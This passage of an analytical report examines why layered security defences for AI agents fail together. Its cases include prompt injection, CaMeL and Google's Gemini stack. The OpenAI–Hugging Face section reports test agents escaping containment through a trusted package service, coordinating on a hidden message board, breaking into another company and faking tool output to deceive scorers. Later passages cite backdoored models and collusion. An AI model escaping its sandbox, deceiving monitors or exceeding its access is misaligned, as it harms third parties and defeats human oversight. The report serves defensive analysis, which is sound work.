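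Controls outside the model made the team's work harder. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much more difficult to test. Strict limits on outgoing connections forced the team to do everything through conversation with the agent, which was slower and less reliable. But when an agent could read passwords or keys, the team could often persuade it to reveal them in the chat, which the connection limits did not cover.

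NVIDIA's account of its own exercises agrees with Yang's finding that rules and judges overlap less than judges overlap with one another. But NVIDIA doesn't report the number of agents tested or any success rates, so its account can't be used to measure the difference. NVIDIA also develops a product that provides the kind of controls it recommends.

### One service behind several barriers

The most detailed account of layered defences failing to contain AI agents comes from an accident during a security test. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the defences in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

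Each agent worked in its own sandboxed container, and network controls were supposed to keep it from reaching the internet directly. An agent that needed extra software could get it from an internal package service, which fetched approved material from outside. Monitoring tools scanned for suspicious activity.

The package service undermined two of these barriers at once. Agents could leave notes for one another in it, so they were no longer isolated from each other. Flaws in the service also let them send requests through it to the internet. On 9 July the network controls correctly blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, so the agent went through the package service instead. The controls had an exception for this trusted service, so its flaws let the agent bypass them.

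OpenAI had already repaired the service once. Agents had taken administrator control of it in late June, and their heavy use made it crash on 4 July. The next day, staff found the intrusion and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and removed a login that many agents had shared, but they still relied on the service to keep agents off the internet. The rebuilt service started running early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, an agent reached the internet through it again, using a different, previously unknown flaw.

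The failure also spread more slowly, through training. Agents had first used the service as a message board in May, during training runs, and some of the agents that rebuilt the board in July ran on a model trained during that period. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some use of improvised channels and had probably made the idea more obvious to the model. The containment failure in May thus seems to have made some of the July agents more inclined to test their containment. Engineers usually count a model's learned behaviour and its containment as separate layers, but this model had learned some of its behaviour while the containment was faulty.

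### Alarms without a stop

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI's monitoring detected parts of this well before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and the package service, but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The crash led to a third warning on 5 July, and tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

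The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert. They used login details that other people had accidentally published, then found flaws in Hugging Face's own servers. They went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Some of Hugging Face's layers failed because earlier ones had failed. The agents took credentials for its private network from servers they had already entered, and used them to get around the network protection on its source code.

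Other barriers held. Hugging Face's systems rejected one agent's requests for a wider list of machines and their secrets. Agents proposed a change to a private code project, but it never went into use. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents had caused it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

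The alert that led OpenAI to its own part in the attack came on 19 July, when agents' activity inside its infrastructure produced unusual requests involving account permissions. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies compared their evidence. Hugging Face's defences had detected and ended the attack a week before OpenAI discovered its role while investigating an alert about other activity.

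These alerts show why it is risky to count every monitor as a layer that stops attacks. An alarm stops an attack only if someone understands it and has the authority and willingness to act. At OpenAI, as at the federal agency, one decision to let activity continue could make several detectors useless. That decision was a common cause of failure, although it would not appear on a diagram of the technical controls.

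### Hundreds of agents, one search

Because the agents cooperated, the remaining barriers were much weaker than they would have been against separate attackers. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' work. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

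Agents that share their discoveries can be much more likely to get past layered defences than agents that work separately. Suppose there are three barriers, and each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way past any one of them before its run ends. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three. If 1,000 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about 0.1%. If they share every discovery, the group gets past a barrier when any one agent solves it, and its chance of getting past all three is about 99.99%. These figures assume that the agents' attempts are independent and that a method found by one works for the rest. Copies of the same model probably fail in similar ways, so the real advantage would be smaller, but sharing still lets a group build on its members' partial successes.

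The risk of failure can deter a lone attacker, but it mattered less to the group because a failed experiment ended one run while the others continued. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks, and posted the results for others. Agents coordinating the work looked for volunteers with little time left.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They are less sure how much cooperation helped overall, because it also created conflicts and distractions, and the agents never found the general cheating method they were looking for. OpenAI traces much of the activity to tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

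The agents also interfered with evidence that a later layer might use. At least 96 of the records contained false tool output that the agents created to test ways of deceiving an automated scorer. The examples were small and the preparations for them were visible in the same records, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two reports may describe different logs or different kinds of alteration, and an organisation that relies on such records would need to know which.

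### The safeguards that were switched off

This tested only some of OpenAI's defences. The company had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber-security work, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also lacked the standard instructions that customers' versions receive and the second model that reviews risky actions, which left only containment and monitoring.

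OpenAI later tried to estimate how much the missing layers would have helped. In preliminary tests, its production instructions and software cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI checked. OpenAI also says that a newer system, which monitors the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

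These results suggest that the full stack would have been considerably stronger, but they probably overstate the difference. OpenAI replayed actions by agents that had never faced the reviewer and had no reason to get around it. It also chose what to test after learning what had happened. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people receiving it had stopped the tests and kept them stopped. Staff let the tests continue after the 27 June alert and resumed them two days after the 5 July alert. The outside investigation can't settle how much the full stack would have helped, because its agreed scope didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

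OpenAI now recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security goal, reasoning that a group of agents would then have to get around all of them simultaneously. But its own timeline shows that agents don't have to defeat every control at once, because they can build on what earlier agents achieved. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material for forging logins that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and used it to regain administrator access.

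Other developers reported related failures that summer. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported agents acting beyond their intended limits. According to NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, the agents in all three organisations' cases were running with reduced model safeguards. Misconfigured barriers are real failures that organisations should expect, but these cases don't show how often a complete, correctly configured stack would fail.

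NVIDIA concludes that final authority should rest with infrastructure, because prompts and model safeguards only influence what an agent tries to do. The OpenAI incident partly supports this. The agents had few model safeguards, and only the infrastructure could have stopped them, but it failed because a trusted service had unknown flaws. NVIDIA acknowledges that infrastructure enforcement is not infallible, and calls any path around it a design defect.

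### The cases side by side

The table lists only the main defences in each case. Its third column includes shared designs and habits as well as shared components.

| Case | Layers present | What the failures had in common | What held or detected the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA exercise, federal agency | Firewalls, endpoint software, identity system, security team | Unenrolled accounts, readable detection rules, unread alerts | Separate Windows credentials delayed the team; endpoint software caught some tools |
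| CISA exercise, critical infrastructure | Two endpoint products, website firewall, network monitoring | A shared folder of keys | An endpoint product unknown to the team; a check for unusual key use; separation of industrial devices |
| Exchange Online | Login checks, key expiry, separation of customer types | One signing key | The State Department's rule for unusual mailbox access |
| EchoLeak | Injection classifier, link filter, browser restrictions | Strangers' text and private files read together | Researchers found the flaw before any known misuse |
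| NVIDIA's exercises | Model instructions, model judges, some network limits | Language models enforced both the instructions and the judgements | Limits on users and connections slowed the team |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Containers, network controls, package service, monitoring | The package service, and decisions to let tests continue | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI's alert on account activity exposed the cause |

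## What makes layers fail more independently, and is layering still worth its cost?

The layers in these intrusions often failed together because they shared something, such as a signing key, a package service or a team that did not read its alerts. An organisation can remove many of these shared causes, but it needs several remedies because each addresses a different kind of sharing.

### Different methods and separate credentials

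A second copy of a layer protects mainly against random faults. To remove a shared blind spot, the second layer must use a different method. In Yang's test, fixed rules and a model judge shared far fewer misses than two model judges did, although the rules missed about half of the dangerous actions in areas their developers had not targeted. A different method therefore helps only if it covers the attacks that the first layer misses. The warehouse could limit every robot to walking pace in any aisle where a badge reader has recently registered a person. Nothing written in a delivery note can change that limit, but the rule does not protect a visitor without a badge.

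Giving layers separate credentials and administrators removes another shared cause of failure, the single account that controls several of them. The Exchange Online intrusion showed how much access one key can give. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, so security teams must also check on whose behalf an agent is acting. Separation can fail without anyone noticing, for example if one help desk can reset both administrators' passwords. It also creates more accounts to maintain, and the forgotten passwords at the federal agency show the risk of neglecting them.

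### Separate sources of information

Two checks that work by different methods will fail together if they read the same false record. In the warehouse, the judge could compare the aisle records with images from an overhead camera on its own network. The scanners' stopping distance should not depend on the records.

The support for this remedy is mostly indirect and comes from cases where separate information was missing. For example, the federal agency's investigators collected evidence on machines that the intruders controlled. Separate sources can also share a physical weakness, as cameras and LiDAR did with the deformed traffic cone.

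The company must decide what to do when its sources disagree. If each is wrong about an aisle 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree about 2% of the time even without an attacker. The safe choice is to treat every disagreement as a sign that someone is in the aisle, but this will slow the robots about 2% of the time.

### Rules enforced outside the model

Safety instructions and model judges share a weakness because both rely on a language model that reads an attacker's words and then decides what to do. In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), by contrast, one language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot use any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the tags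 against fixed policies before each use of a tool (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

In a warehouse built this way, the planning model would never read a delivery note. An instruction hidden in a note might make the second model report the wrong number of pallets, but it could not add a step to the plan.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether this protection survives when a central agent hands tasks to specialised ones. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. When every agent used CaMeL separately, the rate fell to 0.2%. In every remaining success, one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as a request from its user, even though each agent had followed its own rules. The researchers also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any hierarchy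 of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of their tools returns untrusted data.

Their remedy was to use CaMeL to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. No attack succeeded with CaMeL in place, but the test used a fixed set of attacks rather than an adaptive attacker. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, had resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test could not show any benefit for that model.

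The protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 workplace tasks, using CaMeL for each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. The two strongest models lost less, 13.4 points from CaMeL and another 0.85 from the separate channels.

Those experiments used CaMeL's fixed plans but left its policies empty. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on simulated banking tasks with and without its policies. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 32 of 48 runs without the policies and 18 with them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a much more favourable result, crediting CaMeL with stopping nearly all injections in the same benchmark at comparable task performance. The rerun covered only 16 different tasks, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The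 loss also depends heavily on how strict the policies are.

Garby and colleagues also found places the tags did not reach. CaMeL's software for retrying failed plans ran outside the part that tracks information, so repeated attempts could gradually reveal a secret. A more basic limit appears when a user asks an agent to pay a bill according to a file that an attacker has replaced. The user did ask the agent to follow the file, so a rule about sources cannot block the false payment without also blocking the genuine one.

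### Keeping dangerous abilities apart

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with the design decision behind EchoLeak, in which one assistant read strangers' messages alongside private files. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
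- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

The warehouse agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' notes, has access to the robots' controls and sends the robots commands. The company could accept notes only from trusted staff, let the agent work only on a simulated warehouse, or require a person to approve each movement. None of these suits a business that moves thousands of pallets a day. It might be more practical to have one agent turn notes into a few fixed fields, such as a quantity and a date, and another plan the movements from those fields. The second agent would then never read a supplier's sentences, although it could still receive a false quantity.

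Meta supports the rule with worked examples rather than measurements, and presents it as a supplement to other security principles. It cautions that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a briefing from an industry body of AI developers, warns that approval requests which people click through create an illusion of oversight. The briefing also says that an agent's memory can carry corrupt information from one task to the next. That could undermine Meta's rule, which counts properties within one session, because an instruction from an untrusted note read yesterday might return today as the agent's own memory.

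### Interlocks, safe stops and smaller failures

An interlock that no network command can change prevents an intruder on the network from disabling a physical layer through that route. The company could lock each scanner's stopping distance inside the device, so that changing it requires a key and a visit to the robot. Someone would also need to check that the lock is on, because the Saudi plant had a switch of this kind on its safety controllers, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

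A fixed setting also has to suit the worst conditions. In the earlier example, a robot carrying a heavy load on a wet floor needed four metres to stop, but its scanner covered only three. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a mechanical limit that lowered the top speed by about 13% would reduce the four metres to three. The company would want an even lower limit to allow for reaction time. The limit would apply on every journey, including the great majority with light loads and dry floors.

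If the agent waits whenever a check is unavailable, an attacker can't remove a layer by crashing it, but each required check becomes another way to stop work. If a check is available 99.5% of the time, the agent spends about 44 hours a year waiting for it. With three such checks, the wait is about 131 hours if their outages are independent, and an attacker can add to that total by causing more outages. Staff who lose that much time may look for a way to skip the checks. Stopping may itself be dangerous for a car on a motorway, so its designers need another safe response, such as slowing down and pulling over.

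Limiting what one compromise can reach reduces the harm from a joint failure rather than its frequency. According to the Frontier Model Forum's briefing, a prompt injection may have little effect on an agent in a tight sandbox, but it could expose data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. The Forum suggests granting permissions only for the current task and revoking them afterwards, though this is awkward for recurring jobs such as daily calendar updates. If the warehouse had 40 robots in four equal zones, with separate credentials for each zone, a stolen credential would control 10 robots instead of 40. That would considerably limit the disruption, though a single robot could still injure someone.

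### How Google layers Gemini's defences

Google combines several of these remedies in its Gemini agent, which can browse websites, run code and work with a user's files. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes five layers of defence.

| Layer | What it does | Does it depend on a language model? | What it shares with other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Compute Engine | Runs browsing and code in isolated virtual machines | No | Google's cloud |
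| Prompt-injection defences | Scan incoming content, check the model and restrict outgoing links | Partly; the link rules do not | The model checks share the model that does the task |
| Policy Guardian | Checks commands, scripts and file changes before they run | Partly; fixed rules come first, then a model judge | The user's request and the session history |
| Action Safety Agent | Checks actions on websites and connected tools, and asks the user to confirm important ones | Probably, since Google calls it an agent | The user's request and the steps so far |
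| User takeover | Hands the browser to the user at sign-in pages | A person acts, but software has to recognise the moment | The browser in Google's cloud |

The design's layers work in different ways. The virtual machines and link rules don't rely on a model to recognise an attack, and Google says it uses the link rules because no detector catches every injection. The Action Safety Agent still checks high-impact actions when a user has given a tool permanent permission, so a careless approval doesn't remove that layer.

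Some of the five checks overlap. Policy Guardian's judge and the Action Safety Agent both compare an action with the user's request and the history of the session. If an attacker can make that history misleading, both may accept the same bad action. Google does not say whether the models in the different layers share a base model.

The order of Policy Guardian's checks matters too. Its rules quickly pass routine commands, and the judge examines ambiguous or risky ones. A dangerous command that the rules mistake for a routine one may never reach the judge. If the rules wrongly passed 5% of dangerous commands and the judge missed 10% of the rest, together they would miss 14.5%, which is more than the judge would miss if it examined every command. This arrangement saves time, but the commands that the rules pass get only one check.

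Google publishes no failure rates for individual layers or for the layers combined. A reader can tell that the design avoids some obvious common causes of failure, but not how often an attack gets through every layer.

### Testing the whole stack

Before launch, Google's red teams attacked the whole Gemini system, planting hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages. Google now reruns what they found as automated tests. Attacking the assembled system is the only direct way to measure its joint miss rate, but you can't tell from one overall figure which layers share a weakness. The warehouse company would have to look for shared weaknesses separately, and it could start by listing what each layer depends on.

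| Dependency | Access control | Judge | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aisle records | No | Yes | Yes, if they set the stopping distance |
| Site network | Yes | Yes | Only for changes to settings |
| Staff who answer alerts | Yes | Yes | No |

Any row with more than one "yes" is a possible common cause. The map takes little effort to make, but it includes only the dependencies that someone has thought of. For example, it would not show that the judge's developers and the scanner's designers had both overlooked stacked boxes.

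Testers would then attack the complete system, with every layer active and in its usual order. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that changing the order of the safeguards creates a different system. A padded dummy would stand in for the person, and an attack would count as a success only if a robot reached the dummy. Because alarms help only if someone acts on them, the staff who answer them should take part in the test, without knowing when the attacks will come.

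The testers should also try each attack with the defences switched off. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of their 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed actions that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Such attacks fail before any policy has to act, so including them makes the policies look stronger than they are. The testers should repeat the attacks as well. After two runs of Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks on Llama-2, no pair of layers had failed together more often than attacks on the bare model succeeded, but that result did not hold in the third run.

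Next, the company would assume that it had lost one layer and test the others. This would show how much depends on the missing layer. It would also make correlation easier to measure, because joint failures of three good layers may be too rare to count, but two layers fail together more often. With the scanner switched off, about 3 of 300 attacks should get past the other two layers if their 10% miss rates are independent. With the mixture of easy and hard attacks described earlier, about 20 would get through. A few hundred trials are therefore enough to distinguish the two cases, although results for pairs can't establish how often all three layers fail.

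Finally, testers would change two surfaces together. Suppose a false staff schedule alone leads to a collision with the dummy in 4% of trials, and a blocked camera alone in 5%. If the two manipulations worked independently, doing both should cause a collision in about 9% of trials. A result of 40% would show that the schedule and the camera had each been preventing collisions when the other was compromised, and that the attacker had removed both protections. The twelve surfaces that Liu and colleagues list make 66 pairs, so the company should begin with the pairs connected in the dependency map.

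### Alignment techniques that share failure conditions

AI developers also rely on layering in training, where they hope that several alignment techniques, methods of making a model behave as intended, will make up for one another's failures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven of these techniques by asking whether each might fail under seven conditions:

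- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, often in lost performance.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat checks on one another.
- Narrow training: training on one bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many others.
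- Checking: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "X" means the technique may fail under that condition, a dash means it should not, and a question mark means Dung and Mai consider the answer unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Checking | Generalisation |
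|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate a model's answers | – | X | X | – | X | X | X |
| AI feedback: a model rates them by written principles | – | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | – | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Debate: two models argue before a human judge | ? | X | – | X | X | X | X |
| Representation engineering: developers adjust a model's internal activity | – | – | X | – | – | – | X |
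| Scientist AI: a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | X | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification: people split hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then train on the results | X | – | – | – | – | – | X |

The techniques in the first three rows are the easiest to use with today's models, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. Adding AI feedback to human feedback protects against none of the conditions under which human feedback may fail. Debate and representation engineering share only one clear failure condition, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve in case conditions change.

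These entries are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable even by their own account. For instance, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both. The table also leaves out how likely each condition is. Two techniques that share six unlikely conditions might fail together less often than two that share one likely condition.

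Two techniques that fail under the same condition can still fail on different occasions. Suppose that both fail only under a condition that holds in 5% of cases, and that each then fails half the time, independently of the other. Each fails in 2.5% of cases overall, and both fail together in 1.25%. That is twenty times the rate you would get by multiplying their overall failure rates, but half the failure rate of either technique used alone.

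There is some experimental evidence that different training methods can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave a model a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. Human feedback, training on good examples and training against attacks did not reliably remove the behaviour, even in combination.

### When more guards make a site less safe

Correlation makes an added layer less useful, but an added layer can also do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, questioned this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that more guards could produce less security. He gave three reasons:

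- Common-mode error: an added guard can defeat the others, for example by secretly working for the attackers.
- Social shirking: each guard makes less effort, expecting the others to deal with any problem.
- Overcompensation: an organisation that feels safer takes more risks.

The first reason can outweigh the benefit of extra guards, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each guard at a site misses 30% of intruders, independently of the others, and has a 1% chance of being an insider who can let attackers past everyone. An attack then has about a 31% chance of success with one guard and 4.7% with four. With ten, the chance rises to 9.6%, because the six extra guards catch few additional intruders and each could be an insider. The best number of guards depends on the two rates, and a site can estimate the chance of an insider only very roughly.

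*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system to examine Sagan's reasons why adding guards can reduce security, and the results supported two of them. Common-mode error could make the system less secure as guards were added. Social shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not make additional guards harmful. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often real sites have passed the point where another guard does harm.

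Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as technical components that don't affect one another. He thought the same issues arise in almost any system where managers decide how many people to assign to a critical task. The federal agency is a good example, because its staff left one kind of monitoring to their parent organisation when nobody there was doing it. Another would be two warehouse supervisors who both approve an agent's plan because each assumes the other has read it.

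Sagan's argument applies less directly to a device that can only stop things. A second scanner on a robot works the same whether or not the first one is there, and if it can only apply the brakes, a fault in it can't prevent the first from doing so. The danger returns when the new layer can control the others. A central console that adjusts every scanner adds a way to disable them all, even though it may look like an extra safeguard. Software can also have the same effect as the dishonest guard without any intent. OpenAI's package service, for example, gave agents a route around the barrier it was meant to support.

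### What extra layers cost and what they buy

If any layer can block an action, false alarms add up. Suppose each of the warehouse's three layers wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate actions. If they always block the same ones, the company loses 2% of its work, but if their mistakes are independent, it loses 5.9%. The overlap that weakens protection against attacks also keeps false alarms down, so a layer that works by a different method may add more of them than one that works like the others.

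Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven layers around Vicuna overlapped in this way. When tested separately, they refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them, compared with 81 expected if their refusals had been independent. The full stack refused 83, as mentioned earlier, so assembling the layers removed the advantage of this overlap. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests. The priming prompt, which did nothing against the recombining attack, refused 39 of the first 100 by itself. The company should also measure false alarms on the assembled stack, since separate tests can underestimate them.

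A layer's delay limits where it can be used. If a judge takes two seconds to check a plan, a robot moving at two metres per second covers four metres in that time. The judge can approve a route in advance, but only a fast layer on the robot can react in time to a person who steps into the aisle.

Every layer also adds software to update, credentials to protect and settings that could be wrong. If managers multiply the layers' miss rates and conclude that only 1 attack in 1,000 will succeed, they may let people and robots share more aisles. But with the mix of easy and hard attacks, 55 in 1,000 would succeed, and more people would be near the robots when they did.

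Layering can still be worthwhile when the layers don't fail independently. Even the six-layer stack without the guard model was somewhat harder to beat than its best single layer, although the gain was less than half of what was expected from the separate tests.

Layers can also give defenders more time to notice an attack. Suppose an intruder needs ten days to get past each layer, and staff have a 5% chance of noticing the intrusion each day. The intruder has a 60% chance of finishing undetected with one layer and a 21% chance with three, even though every layer is eventually breached. This benefit depends on someone reading the alerts. If there is a 30% chance that nobody does, the intruder's chance with three layers rises to 45%.

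Whether another layer is worth adding then depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose the warehouse faces 20 serious attacks a year, with the same mixture of easy and hard ones. A second layer would prevent about two successful attacks every three years, and a third layer would prevent one every four years. The third layer would be easy to justify if a successful attack could kill someone, but much harder to justify if an attack would only delay a delivery and the layer blocked hundreds of legitimate orders.

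The company should also compare adding a layer with removing a shared cause of failure. In the earlier example of the shared maintenance account, a company with two layers would gain more by splitting up the account than by adding a third layer that depended on it. It would also avoid the maintenance and false alarms that a new layer would bring.
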